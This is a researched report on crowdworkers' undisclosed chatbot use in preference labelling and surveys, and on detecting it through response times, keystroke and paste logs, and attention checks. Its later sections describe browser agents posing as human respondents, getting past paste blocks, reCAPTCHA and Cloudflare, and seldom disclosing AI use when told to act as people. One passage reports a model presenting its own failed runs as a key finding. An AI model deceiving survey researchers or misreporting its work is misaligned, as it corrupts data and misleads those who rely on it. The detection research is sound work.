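Some of the shift may be an improvement, because people overlook some themes when they have 20 to consider, and a suggestion can remind them. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent correct answers, so they could show that the labels moved towards the model but not that they became worse. Their set-up also differs from undisclosed use. Every annotator in the assisted groups saw a suggestion, whereas only some workers in a contaminated dataset use a model. But a worker who submits a model's answer unread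 accepts all of it. The researchers also caution that expert annotators may be harder to sway than crowdworkers.

### Less varied answers

Written answers also become more alike. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* repeated the abstract-summarising task of Veselovsky and colleagues with Prolific workers. Summaries that a classifier labelled AI-written scored 45.6% on a homogeneity measure, against 27.1% for those it labelled human. They also scored higher on a measure of similarity in meaning, at 91.4 against 87.4.

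The comparison is slightly circular, because a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's style will group together summaries that share that style. Measures to discourage AI use cut it by almost half at best, but had no significant effect on homogeneity, possibly because most workers in the study were not using AI to begin with, so reducing its use could change the average only slightly.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claims more broadly that different language models give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests. If so, a requester could not count on variety from workers who use different chatbots. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes much of the evidence. The original work compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and any two answers to one question will look similar by that standard. It also collected no human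 answers for comparison. The critique leaves open whether the effect is real, and finds that prompting alone can make models' answers more varied. The crowd-work study does include a human comparison, but only for summaries of scientific abstracts, which leave less room for variety than a critique or an opinion.

In human-feedback data, the loss matters most in written critiques and opinion surveys. If 5% of people object to a reply for a reason that no chatbot mentions, a requester can learn of it only from those people's own words. If they submit chatbot text that makes the most common point instead, the objection disappears from the data.

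### Models that favour their own output

When a worker asks a chatbot which reply is better, it may favour one that it or a related model wrote, a bias researchers call self-preference. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's own answers may actually be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a model's scores for its own replies with separate "gold" judgements of their quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) uses tasks with right answers, so a model that chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one has clearly made an error.

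Even that error may not be favouritism, because a model that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it. To separate the two explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions on which a model's own answer was wrong or inferior and recorded the probability that it voted for that answer over a reference answer. They then swapped in another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question and recorded the probability again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

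Over 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after accounting for how often models voted for comparable answers by other models. On a reading-comprehension test, the small model Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong answers even more often. Gemma 2 9B, another small model, did show self-preference. It voted for its own inferior replies to general requests 43.5% of the time, 22.9 points more than for comparable replies by other models. More of the self-preference tended to remain on subjective tasks than on mathematics, although the researchers relied on other models to decide which reply was better on the subjective tasks.

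This result corrects the explanation for the bad votes, but a requester whose workers copy the model's votes gets wrong labels whether the cause is favouritism or inability. Newer models still fall short on demanding work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI does itself, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. In an earlier round of the test, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding. A model that misses such a flaw in its own work may well miss it when comparing that work with someone else's.

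The bias can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied models that score image captions, found signs of it in nine of 12 pairings among models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, but GPT-4o showed little preference for its own captions. The size of the problem therefore depends on which chatbot workers use and where the replies come from. Self-preference could change the winner of a comparison between rival companies' chatbots, but it gives no reason to choose either reply if the same model wrote both.

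### Contaminated human baselines

Developers also use human answers to evaluate models, and copied answers can distort the result even if nobody trains on them. Schroeder and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which is 1 when two sets of labels match exactly and 0 when they have nothing in common. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided crowd's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. The models' labels were the same both times, so the scores rose only because the human labels were closer to them.

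Labels that workers copy from one company's chatbot can inflate the score of another company's model, so a requester isn't safe just because the workers didn't use the model being graded. When the researchers treated GPT-4's labels as correct, Llama scored 0.62, well above the 0.44 it scored against labels from unaided people.

Copied labels can make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on what the evaluation measures. Suppose a model agrees with honest people on 70% of comparisons, and 30% of the "human" labels are copies of its own. Its measured agreement with people is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79%, which overstates the true figure by 9 points. Now suppose the workers also copy 30% of their answers on a test where the model scores 90% and people score 70%. The measured human average is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 76%, so the model's lead over people appears to be 14 points instead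 of 20.

### When a model's labels are good enough

Many developers use AI labels on purpose. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) traces the practice to Bai and colleagues, who in 2022 trained a reward model on a language model's judgments of which replies were less harmful and people's judgments of which were more helpful. One motive was to save money, and another is that people struggle to judge work that exceeds their own abilities. Some later methods need no new human labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes one that labels new comparisons automatically and keeps only those with high confidence.

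AI labels match human ones reasonably well on some tasks. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared them on 1,000 test examples from three datasets. When Llama 3.1 405B scored the replies, its scores agreed with human preferences 79% of the time on summaries, 74% on helpfulness and 82% on harmlessness. When it chose between the replies directly, agreement fell to 73%, 68% and 60%. Agreement therefore depends a great deal on how the model is prompted, which a requester can't control when workers use AI.

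People are an imperfect standard too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they repeated their own choices only 68% of the time, so a model that agrees with human labels 74% of the time may be about as good a guide as another person. The tasks differ, though, and an average can hide where the disagreements fall. In *Artificial Hivemind*, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with people's across all comparisons, but roughly zero among those with the most similar human scores. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since there is little to predict when human scores barely differ. Still, the result gives no reason to trust a model on the close comparisons where copied labels most easily reverse a majority.

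The harm thus depends on what the labels are for. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends AI feedback for well-defined tasks with objective measures of performance, and human feedback for values and subjective judgements. If a requester wants to know whether a program runs or whether a summary keeps the main facts, an answer copied from an AI may be better than the annotator's own. In the crowd-work study, summaries that the classifier labelled AI-written kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for those it labelled human. If the requester wants to learn how people summarise or which reply they like, AI-written summaries and labels are useless regardless of quality.

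Hiding AI use does harm even when the answers are good. A developer who openly uses a model to label data knows which model and prompt produced each label. They can test the model against a human sample, give its labels less weight, and avoid using it to grade related models. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* proposes a way to weight mixed preference data, which it describes as noisy and often based on model judges. When workers hide their AI use, the developer pays human rates for labels a model could have produced cheaply, and records them as human.

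### Deployed models and model collapse

No published study appears to have traced a fault in a deployed model to workers' undisclosed AI use. Reward models trained on openly mixed labels do not show how much harm undisclosed use causes, because their developers chose which judgements to hand to a model. A direct test would be to replace 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels in a clean human dataset with a chatbot's, train a reward model on each version, and compare the models on preferences collected under supervision. Finding the damage in an existing product would also require the original labels and a way to tell which ones workers had copied, and outsiders rarely have either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the secrecy of industrial work already prevents the simpler check of whether a finished model behaves as the instructions to its annotators specified.

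Some people fear a more dramatic outcome called model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output get steadily worse. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* mentions this risk and cites a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. The researchers trained a language model on human text, trained the next model on text the first one generated, and repeated the cycle. Rare material disappeared first, and quality declined over the generations. When they kept a tenth of the original human data in each round, the decline was much smaller.

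In those experiments, each generation of model learned to imitate text, and the previous model's output replaced most or all of the human data. Neither condition fits preference labels well. A reward model learns to choose between replies, not to write them, and honest workers keep adding new human judgements. The conditions fit better for written critiques and for the example answers that workers are asked to write for a chatbot to imitate, especially if a model wrote most of them.

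A loop could preserve errors in preference labels. In the earlier example, a chatbot wrongly favours B, 30% of workers copy it, and the observed share for A is 42%. A new chatbot trained on those labels also favours B. If 30% of workers then copy the new one, the share is 42% again. The error does not grow, because the other 70% still judge for themselves, but it would persist through every later generation until the contamination rate on that comparison fell below 17%.

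## Checking response times

Preference labels contain no writing to examine, but a platform can record how long a worker spent on each one. Testing companies have used such records since exams moved to computers, mostly to detect item preknowledge, where a candidate has seen some of the questions before the exam. Like a worker who copies from a chatbot, such a candidate doesn't have to work out the answer. But the worker needs time to get the answer from the chatbot, while the candidate can recall it from memory.

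### Separating the worker's speed from the task's length

Fifteen seconds is quick for comparing two essays and slow for a yes-or-no question, so a raw time means little on its own. The standard model, from van der Linden's *A lognormal model for response times on test items*, accounts for the item and the person separately:

ln T = β − τ + ε

T is the time in seconds and ln is the natural logarithm, which suits times because they can't fall below zero but are occasionally very long. β (beta) is the item's time demand and τ (tau) is the worker's speed. ε (epsilon) is random variation, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1/α, where α (alpha) is the item's precision. When α is high, times on the item stay close to their expected value.

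Take a task with β = 4.0 and α = 2, and a slightly fast worker with τ = 0.2. The expected log time is 3.8, which corresponds to a typical time of 45 seconds. About two-thirds of the worker's times on such tasks should fall between 27 and 74 seconds. If the worker takes 15 seconds, the log time is 2.7, and the standardised residual is

z = α × (ln T − (β − τ)) = 2 × (2.7 − 3.8) = −2.2

An honest worker would be this fast on about 1.5% of such tasks, so a single residual of −2.2 in a hundred tasks is no cause for suspicion.

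The time demand of a task differs from its difficulty. *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (van der Linden, 2009) gives the example of adding an extra number to a sum, which makes it take longer but hardly makes it more difficult. Difficult items usually take longer, but on the quantitative section of the GMAT, a business school admission test, the correlation between difficulty and time demand was −0.33. A requester should therefore estimate β from other people's times on the task rather than from how hard it looks.

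*R-package LNIRT for joint modeling of response accuracy and times* describes software that can fit the model even when people have answered different items, as annotators usually have. But the software can't make up for having too few response times per item. If only four other workers have done the task above, and the requester knows their speeds, the estimate of β has a standard error of 0.25. Allowing for this error shrinks the residual from −2.2 to −2.0. With three to five annotators per comparison, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, a requester may do better to predict β from the type of task and the number of words to read.

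### Combining the residuals

*Testing for aberrant behavior in response time modeling*, by Marianti, Fox and colleagues, presents a person-fit statistic for response times, which is the sum of a worker's squared residuals. If the model is right, an honest worker's total follows a chi-square distribution and averages one per item. Over ten items, it should average 10 and exceed 18.3 only 5% of the time.

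Squaring makes every residual positive, so the total doesn't distinguish fast work from slow work. To tell them apart, a requester can add the residuals with their signs and divide by the square root of the number of items. For an honest worker, this statistic falls below −1.64 about 5% of the time.

| Ten residuals | Sum of squares | Signed statistic |
|---|---|---|
| All −2 (consistently very fast) | 40 | −6.3 |
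| All +2 (consistently very slow) | 40 | +6.3 |
| Five of −2 and five of +2 | 40 | 0 |
| All −1 (consistently a little fast) | 10 | −3.2 |

The sum of squares would flag the first three workers equally but not the fourth, whose total is exactly the average expected of an honest worker. The signed statistic flags the fourth worker but misses the third, who might be copying some answers quickly and struggling with others.

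The signed statistic works only if the requester estimates the worker's speed, τ, from other data, such as earlier tasks or a supervised session. If they estimate τ from the same ten times, the estimate absorbs any overall quickness and the residuals cancel out. For example, when a worker copies every answer and so finishes every task four times as fast as they otherwise would, their estimated speed rises by ln 4, or 1.39, and the residuals don't change. The sum of squares therefore can't detect the copying either.

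### Patterns to look for

The simplest check compares the time a worker spent with the amount of text. If a conversation and two replies come to 900 words and the worker submits a choice after 20 seconds, they would have had to read 2,700 words a minute, roughly ten times an ordinary reading speed. A requester might set a minimum of 90 seconds, which allows for 600 words a minute. Honest workers will sometimes finish faster, for example when one reply is a one-line refusal and the choice is obvious, so it is better to count how often each worker falls below the minimum. If supervised workers do so on 5% of tasks, someone who does so on 40 of 100 stands out. Flagging the fastest 5% of workers is a worse rule, because it flags 5% even when everyone is honest.

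A worker who copies may also spend about as long on short tasks as on long ones, since pasting 900 words into a chatbot takes no longer than pasting 100. Honest people's times tend to rise and fall together because some tasks take longer than others. Van der Linden compared two unrelated college students from a large test and found a correlation of 0.89 between their times on its first 15 items. A requester can check whether a worker's log times similarly follow the tasks' time demands (β), but the tasks must vary in length. With α = 2, an honest worker's log times should have a correlation of about 0.85 with β if the standard deviation of β across tasks is 0.8, but only 0.37 if it is 0.2. In the second case, about one honest worker in 20 would show no positive correlation over 20 tasks.

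A sudden change in speed may mark when a worker began using a chatbot. Suppose the estimated speed is 0.1 over a worker's first 20 tasks and 0.6 over the next 20, again with α = 2. The standard error of the difference is 0.16, so the change of 0.5 is about three standard errors, and the worker now takes 40% less time per task. A requester who tries every dividing point and reports the largest change needs a stricter threshold, because this amounts to running many tests.

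For written answers, a long pause followed by an almost instant answer suggests that the text came from elsewhere. The total time can look normal, so the platform has to record when the worker starts to enter the answer as well as when they submit it. This pattern doesn't help with preference labels, because an honest worker also reads for a minute or two and then clicks once.

### How well timing checks work in exams

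Toton and Maynes (2019), in *Detecting Examinees With Pre-knowledge in Experimental Data*, ran an experiment in which they knew who had seen the questions. They gave 93 psychology students a 25-item mathematics test from the GRE, an exam for graduate school admission. Before the test, 30 students spent up to 20 minutes studying 12 of the items, and another 30 studied the same items with the correct answers marked. On those 12 items, students who had not seen them averaged 77 seconds, those who had seen only the questions averaged 33, and those who had also seen the answers averaged 20. The groups did not differ significantly on the other 13 items.

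The researchers standardised each log time against the times of unprepared students who had also got the item right (or wrong). They then used a program to sort the students into two groups without information on who had studied. Of the 70 students with complete data, it placed 68 correctly, including all 24 unprepared students. Its sensitivity was 96% and its false positive rate was zero, although a true rate as high as 12% could still produce no errors among 24 people. The unprepared students' times were also standardised against those of their own group, which probably made them look more typical than a new group of honest students would.

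Using only the unprepared students for comparison mattered a great deal. The 60 students with preknowledge gave about 720 answers to items they had studied. The whole dataset had 521 extremely fast answers when measured against the unprepared students, but only 57 when measured against everyone, because the students with preknowledge had lowered the average and widened the spread. A requester whose workforce already relies on chatbots faces the same problem and would need times from supervised workers or from before chatbots were common. Annotation's lack of right answers may matter less, since Toton and Maynes still found 504 extremely fast answers when they ignored whether answers were correct.

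The students who had seen only the questions were also fast, and the sorting program did not separate them from those who had seen the answers. Familiarity with a text was enough to speed people up. An honest annotator who has read a conversation in an earlier task may be quick the second time for the same reason.

Response-time checks can miss cheaters who are consistently fast. In *A new method for cheating detection during computerized adaptive testing*, Bungaro, Matteucci and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which a computer chooses each question based on earlier answers. Their method recalculated the sum of squared residuals after each question. They simulated groups of 100 candidates, 20 of whom knew some or all of the questions in the main bank and answered those four times as fast. The false positive rate was 4.3%. The method detected about 96% of cheaters when they knew half or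 three-quarters of the bank, but only 10.7% when they knew all of it, because they were then equally fast throughout and the method treated them as naturally quick people.

The researchers fixed this by checking speed first. After five questions, anyone working at more than twice the average speed received four questions from a secure bank. Cheaters slowed down on these, and the researchers used the change in speed to identify them. Sensitivity for those who knew the whole main bank rose to 88.5%, with the same false positive rate.

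A worker with a chatbot is most like the candidate who knows every question, because the chatbot can attempt any task. If 100 of 1,000 workers copied everything, a check with the unrepaired method's error rates would flag 11 of them and 39 honest workers, so only about one flag in five would be right. A requester has no bank of tasks that chatbots cannot attempt, but a few supervised tasks could serve the same purpose. In Bungaro and colleagues' design, a false flag does almost no harm, since the candidate just gets different questions. A 4.3% false positive rate would be far more serious if flagged workers lost their jobs.

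Results on real exams are weaker than on simulated ones. *Speed Difference Detection Based on Response Time Data* (Xin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared each candidate's speed on leaked questions with their speed on the rest. It tested three statistics on a 170-question exam taken by 1,624 people, with 64 leaked questions and 41 candidates marked as suspicious in the original dataset. The statistics flagged 13, 11 and 9 people. Even if all 13 were among the 41, the most lenient statistic would have found under a third of them. The marks are not proof of cheating, so some of the candidates it missed may not have cheated. In simulations, all three statistics kept false positives under control, but they identified a candidate accurately only if that person knew at least 20% of the questions in advance.

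*Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations* estimated the model from candidates who took an exam soon after it was introduced, before its questions had much chance to leak, and then looked for unexpectedly fast correct answers among later candidates. On one exam, it flagged 2 of 1,172 candidates and 2 of 111 questions. On another, which was adaptive, it flagged none. There was no independent record of who cheated, so these low counts could mean either that few people did or that the method missed them.

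Cao (2025), in *Advancing test security*, combined response times with right and wrong answers in a model that can be used without knowing in advance which questions have leaked. The model was reliable in simulations where 40% of the questions had leaked and 20% of the candidates had seen them, provided the cheating changed their behaviour enough. It performed less well on real data, possibly because real candidates behave in more complicated ways and also cheat by other means.

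### Times of people who used a chatbot

There is very little evidence on how long workers take when they secretly use a model. Xu and Malkin logged timing for all 250 of their survey respondents but could not confirm who had used AI, so their data can't be used to estimate a timing check's sensitivity or false positive rate. They had hoped to get confirmed cases from a pilot study, in which 88 student volunteers answered the survey with or without a chatbot, as instructed. But the supervised students behaved differently from people online. For example, they did not browse other websites during the survey, whereas paid respondents often did.

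The best available measurements come from people who used a chatbot openly. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 836 Prolific participants to do short tasks alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window on the same page, while a hidden timer ran. The 24 tasks ranged from naming an Olympic medallist to summarising a long article. Overall, the two groups took about the same time. People with the chatbot were 26 seconds faster on average on the harder tasks, but no faster or slower on the easy ones. They were significantly faster on only three tasks: finding ten other words for "enjoy", summarising a long article and editing a long text.

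Participants with the chatbot were much slower on one task, taking 111 seconds longer to write an argument with the same logical form as an example. GPT-4o tended to give wordy answers that were hard to follow, and people spent nearly two minutes longer dealing with its answer than writing the prompt. Across all tasks, the model took only about three seconds on average to generate a reply. People spent the rest of the time asking, reading and deciding what to submit. Even copying the instructions straight into the chat did not make them significantly faster.

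A worker who hides their use of a chatbot may take longer still, because they have to switch between windows and may reword the answer to sound like them. They may still find this worthwhile because the chatbot saves effort. Yu and colleagues' participants rated the work as less demanding with the chatbot, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. A separate group, asked to guess, expected AI to save more than a minute per task, so people may turn to a chatbot to save time even if it doesn't make them faster.

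The laziest copying can probably be faster than these results suggest. The researchers excluded wrong and low-effort answers, which would have removed some of the people who submitted the model's first reply unread. The remaining AI users were fairly conscientious, and checking for fast work would catch few of them. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators were no faster with GPT-4's suggestions either. The researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who took fast completion as a sign of AI use may have been catching hasty workers, whether or not they used a chatbot, and missing patient workers who did.

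### Honest reasons for unusual times

Practice makes people faster, but the effect was small within a single sitting of the licensing exam for American accountants. Van der Linden reports that speed stayed nearly constant after a brief warm-up. Items took about a minute, and average times on the earliest ones were at most 1.3 seconds longer than expected. An annotator, however, may do the same kind of task for weeks. The LNIRT package can model gradual changes in a person's speed, so that only abrupt changes stand out. Experienced or skilled annotators may also work faster. Abler candidates were faster on the accountants' exam but slower on the GMAT, so a requester who assumes that fast annotators are poor ones may lose some of the best.

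Some honest workers skim. They read the first paragraph of each reply, notice that one is based on a misreading of the question, and choose the other. The requester may not want them to skim, but the judgement is still their own. People also read long texts in different ways. Van der Linden warns that reading tests are harder to model because some candidates read the whole passage first and others go back and forth between it and the questions. Annotators comparing two replies can likewise read each one in full first or go back and forth between them.

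Disabilities can shorten or lengthen response times. A blind worker may listen to text through a screen reader set to a very high speed, while someone with dyslexia or limited use of their hands may need much longer than the model predicts. Dictation can produce a long pause followed by a whole sentence at once, much like pasting. Requesters who use timing checks should let workers explain this without disclosing a diagnosis, and should compare each worker's times with that worker's earlier work instead of a general average.

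Response times can change suddenly when people share a computer or account and one takes over from another. Sharing may break the platform's rules, but the change isn't evidence of AI use. A slow connection can also add loading time to every task, unless the platform starts timing after the page loads.

Interruptions are the biggest problem for the sum of squares. Suppose the worker with an expected time of 45 seconds answers the phone and submits after ten minutes. The residual is 2 × (6.4 − 3.8) = 5.2, and its square is 27. That alone exceeds the limit of 18.3 for ten items, even if the other nine times are ordinary. A requester trying to detect fast work can avoid this by ignoring unusually long times or by capping each residual before squaring it. Neither remedy helps find workers whom AI has slowed down, because their times look much like those of interrupted workers.

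Workers can also disguise their times. The simplest way is to leave one task open for a long while to raise the total, but Toton and Maynes point out that the other answers would still be too fast. A browser agent can wait before each answer and vary the delay with the length of the text. Its times could then match an honest worker's, making the two impossible to distinguish by time alone. Hao and Fauss argue that, because of tools such as ChatGPT, test security research must go beyond scores and response times to the detailed record of what a person does on the page.

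## Checking keystrokes, pasting and browser activity

Writing an answer can take as long as getting one from a chatbot, so completion time alone may not show which a worker did. A requester may be able to tell the difference by adding a short script to the task page that logs key presses, copying, pasting and clicks. The script covers only that page, so if a worker leaves for a minute, the log shows the gap but not whether they used a chatbot, checked a dictionary or took a break.

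| Activity | What the page can record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | Each key and when the worker pressed it | Whether they thought of the words or read them off another screen |
| Copying | The text the worker copied | Whether they wanted an answer, a translation or a definition |
| Pasting | The pasted text and where it went | Who wrote it |
| Switching tabs | When the worker left and returned | What they did elsewhere |
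| Mouse activity | Clicks, movement and scrolling | Whether the choice behind a click was their own |

For preference labels, copying may be the most useful of these signals. A worker who wants a chatbot to compare two replies has to give it the conversation and both replies, and copying that much text can be logged even if the worker's answer is a single click. No published experiment appears to have measured how well this works for preference labels. Logging copies would miss anyone who gives the chatbot a screenshot, and it would cast suspicion on people who copy the text into a translator.

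### Composing, transcribing and pasting

Hao and Fauss divide composing into four activities: thinking of something to say, putting it into words, typing the words and evaluating them. Someone who transcribes a finished text can skip the first two. A composed answer therefore tends to begin with a pause and contain bursts of typing, hesitations and changes of wording. Transcribed text is usually typed more steadily, and most of the corrections fix typing errors. Pasting inserts a whole passage at once.

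A simple measure separates pasting from the other two:

typed share = characters entered by key press / characters in the submitted answer

Suppose an annotator writes a 240-character justification by typing 310 characters and deleting 70. The typed share is 310/240, or 1.29. Someone who transcribes a chatbot's text of the same length and retypes five characters has a typed share of 1.02, and someone who pastes 230 characters and types ten has a typed share of 0.04. A fluent writer can also come close to 1, so pauses and revisions are needed too to distinguish composing from transcribing.

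Hao and Fauss cite a controlled experiment in which a classifier using such features separated copied from original writing with over 95% accuracy. On texts from a large-scale test, accuracy was over 90%. If 100 of 1,000 workers transcribed a model's answers and the classifier misclassified 5% of each group, it would flag 95 of them and 45 honest workers, so about a third of the flags would be wrong. Error rates are probably higher for a 30-word justification, which contains far fewer keystrokes than an essay. *The Typability Index* points out that some passages are unusually hard to type, so slow or halting typing may reflect the text rather than the person.

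### Xu and Malkin's experiments

Xu and Malkin logged all these activities in their drone survey, which 250 people took in July and August 2025. It used multiple-choice and open questions to ask how respondents would feel about a delivery drone filming them in public or through a bedroom window. The survey had five groups of respondents.

| Platform | Version | Respondents | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
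| Prolific | Basic, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | Longer, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | Asked not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | Basic, 5 minutes | 49 | 84% |
| Mechanical Turk | Pasting disabled | 51 | at least 27.5% |

The researchers read every response alongside its log and settled on four signs of AI use:

- The respondent copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere.
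- They pasted at least once for every open question.
- The pasted text contained wording from a chatbot's interface. One respondent pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT" and deleted them before submitting.
- They said they had used AI.

These rules flag fewer people than counting every copy or paste would. Among the 199 respondents who could paste, 31% copied or pasted something, but the rules flagged only 46 (23%). Asking people directly whether they had used AI added little, because 17 of the 19 Mechanical Turk respondents in the basic group who admitted it had already triggered a pasting rule.

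The difference between platforms is far too large to be chance, but the experiment could not establish whether using a longer version or asking people not to use AI makes a difference. The rules flagged four people in the basic Prolific group, one in the group given the longer version and none in the group asked to agree not to use AI. Even without correcting for multiple comparisons, a split as uneven as four to none would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

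Disabling pasting seems to have cut AI use on Mechanical Turk from 84% to 27.5%, but it also removed the main evidence of it, so the researchers had to judge those responses by hand. In that group, 31% said they had used AI. Another 14% of the responses had no keystroke data, which suggests some people had tampered with the script. A missing log is a reason for a requester to look more closely, though a technical fault can also cause it.

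Other activity was less informative. Respondents flagged by the rules clicked about as often as everyone else and, if anything, took longer, with a median of 607 seconds against 372. They switched tabs more, and a rule based on frequent switching agreed with the pasting and self-report rules for 80% of respondents, but flagging nobody would have agreed for 77%. The published figures imply that the tab rule flagged 24 of the 46 respondents those rules had flagged and 18 of the other 153.

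Two researchers also rated how likely it was that a model had written each response. Their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Four-fifths of the people they suspected had also triggered the rules. They cleared 11 people the rules had flagged and suspected six the rules had not flagged.

The suspects answered the survey's two open-ended attention checks differently from the other respondents. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspects named a scientist, including six who chose Alan Turing, compared with only one of the other 153 respondents. When asked the shape of a red ball, 80% of the suspects answered "sphere" or "spherical", while 69% of the others said "round" or "circle". Flagging people who name a scientist would miss most suspects but flag almost nobody else. Flagging people who answer "sphere"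 is riskier, because plenty of people also call a ball a sphere.

A difference in platform weakens all of these comparisons, since 41 of the 46 suspects came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific. The suspects' fondness for Turing could therefore reflect AI use or the habits of a few Mechanical Turk operators with many accounts. Either could also explain why, in the multiple-choice questions, suspects were more comfortable with a drone filming their bedroom. Comparing suspects with others on the same platform would help, but only eight people in the basic Mechanical Turk group were not suspects.

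Xu and Malkin report that their rules caught every response they had flagged as suspicious by hand, but they had derived the rules from those same responses. Because they had no confirmed cases of AI use to test the rules against, the result shows only that the rules match the researchers' judgement, and nobody can correct the 8% and 84% figures for the rules' errors.

The rules also miss chatbot answers that people retype by hand. Xu and Malkin doubt that anyone would do this, since it would save no time. But people also use chatbots to avoid thinking, and retyping a 30-word justification is not much work.

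### What browser agents change

Pasting logs are useful because a person has to carry text from the chatbot to the form. A browser agent may skip that step. In their February 2026 tests, Xu and Malkin gave each agent 30 attempts at each of three versions of the survey. Gemini completed none, and the other two agents' success depended on the version:

| Survey version | Claude | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
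| Basic | 17 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Asked not to use AI | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Pasting disabled | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Perplexity entered text by pasting, so it got stuck when the page blocked pasting. Claude got past the block because it didn't paste, but the page still logged its mouse activity. A written answer entered without any typing or pasting is also suspicious in itself. In 61 of the 63 completed surveys, the agent reported using AI.

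That honesty depends on the instructions. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) told nine agents to answer as people of a given age and gender, and ran each one 40 times on a survey with 18 checks. The agents disclosed AI use in only about 6% of the runs, mostly those with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paste log caught Perplexity's agent and OpenAI's GPT Agent in every run but none of the other seven. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores each visit by how human it looks, caught two agents in every run and missed four others in all or nearly all runs. Cloudflare, a service that screens website traffic, stopped none of the nine, although it blocked another agent that the researchers had tried beforehand.

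Every agent failed at least one check, so Rilla and colleagues recommend combining several checks and paying particular attention to written answers, which differed most from those of 3,242 Prolific respondents. The size of that difference is hard to interpret because the researchers represented each text by 1,024 numbers and added up the differences across all of them, while a measure such as completion time contributed only one number. An average gap of two-thirds of a standard deviation on each number would produce the distance of 21 that they report for the agents built on open models.

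### Attention checks and platform checks

Ordinary attention checks catch people who aren't reading by asking them to do something trivial, such as choosing "disagree" on a particular line. AI models read the questions, so they can pass. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist, built an autonomous agent that answered surveys. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that such agents gave coherent answers and evaded nearly all existing detection methods. The study's abstract, reproduced in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026) found that even agents using small, freely available models passed every attention check on the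 question pages of a mock survey.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than operating inside a panel, where an agent must also have a credible account history and avoid checks across many surveys. They add that Westwood withheld his code, so others can't test the result. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Westwood showed what an agent can do, but his result can't be used to estimate how many workers use one.

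Two studies from 2026 tried to measure that and got different answers. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer elsewhere, and the detected responses looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool, which had made no errors on 125 surveys completed by agents and 124 completed by people. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify this because Prolific has not given them the tool. Even if that result is correct, no errors on 124 people is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 3%, so everyone flagged outside Mechanical Turk could be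 an honest respondent.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on agents, on seven platforms and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests worked, but an ordinary attention check did not. The best test measured typing by combining speed, rhythm, the number of key presses and pasting, and it allowed for autocomplete. It flagged every survey that commercial agents completed under simple instructions and none of the people tested in person. The other four were reCAPTCHA, two hidden instructions and a set of questions that models answer suspiciously well.

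Zhang and colleagues flagged anyone who failed at least one of the five tests, which was 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6% on Prolific, 20% on Qualtrics' panel and 41% on Mechanical Turk. If the tests caught every agent, correcting for false positives would lower the Prolific figure to 3.7% and the Mechanical Turk figure to 39.5%. The true false-positive rate is probably a little higher than 2.4%, since the researchers chose the five tests partly because few of these same people had failed them. A research assistant was also present during the in-person testing, whereas people at home may look up answers or paste their own notes. This could explain much of the gap between this study and the one that Prolific funded, which looked specifically for agents.

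Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) announces that the platform closed permanently on 30 September 2026, so the figures from it are now only historical. Its workers, and anyone who ran bots on it, may have moved elsewhere, so the low rates on other platforms need to be measured again.

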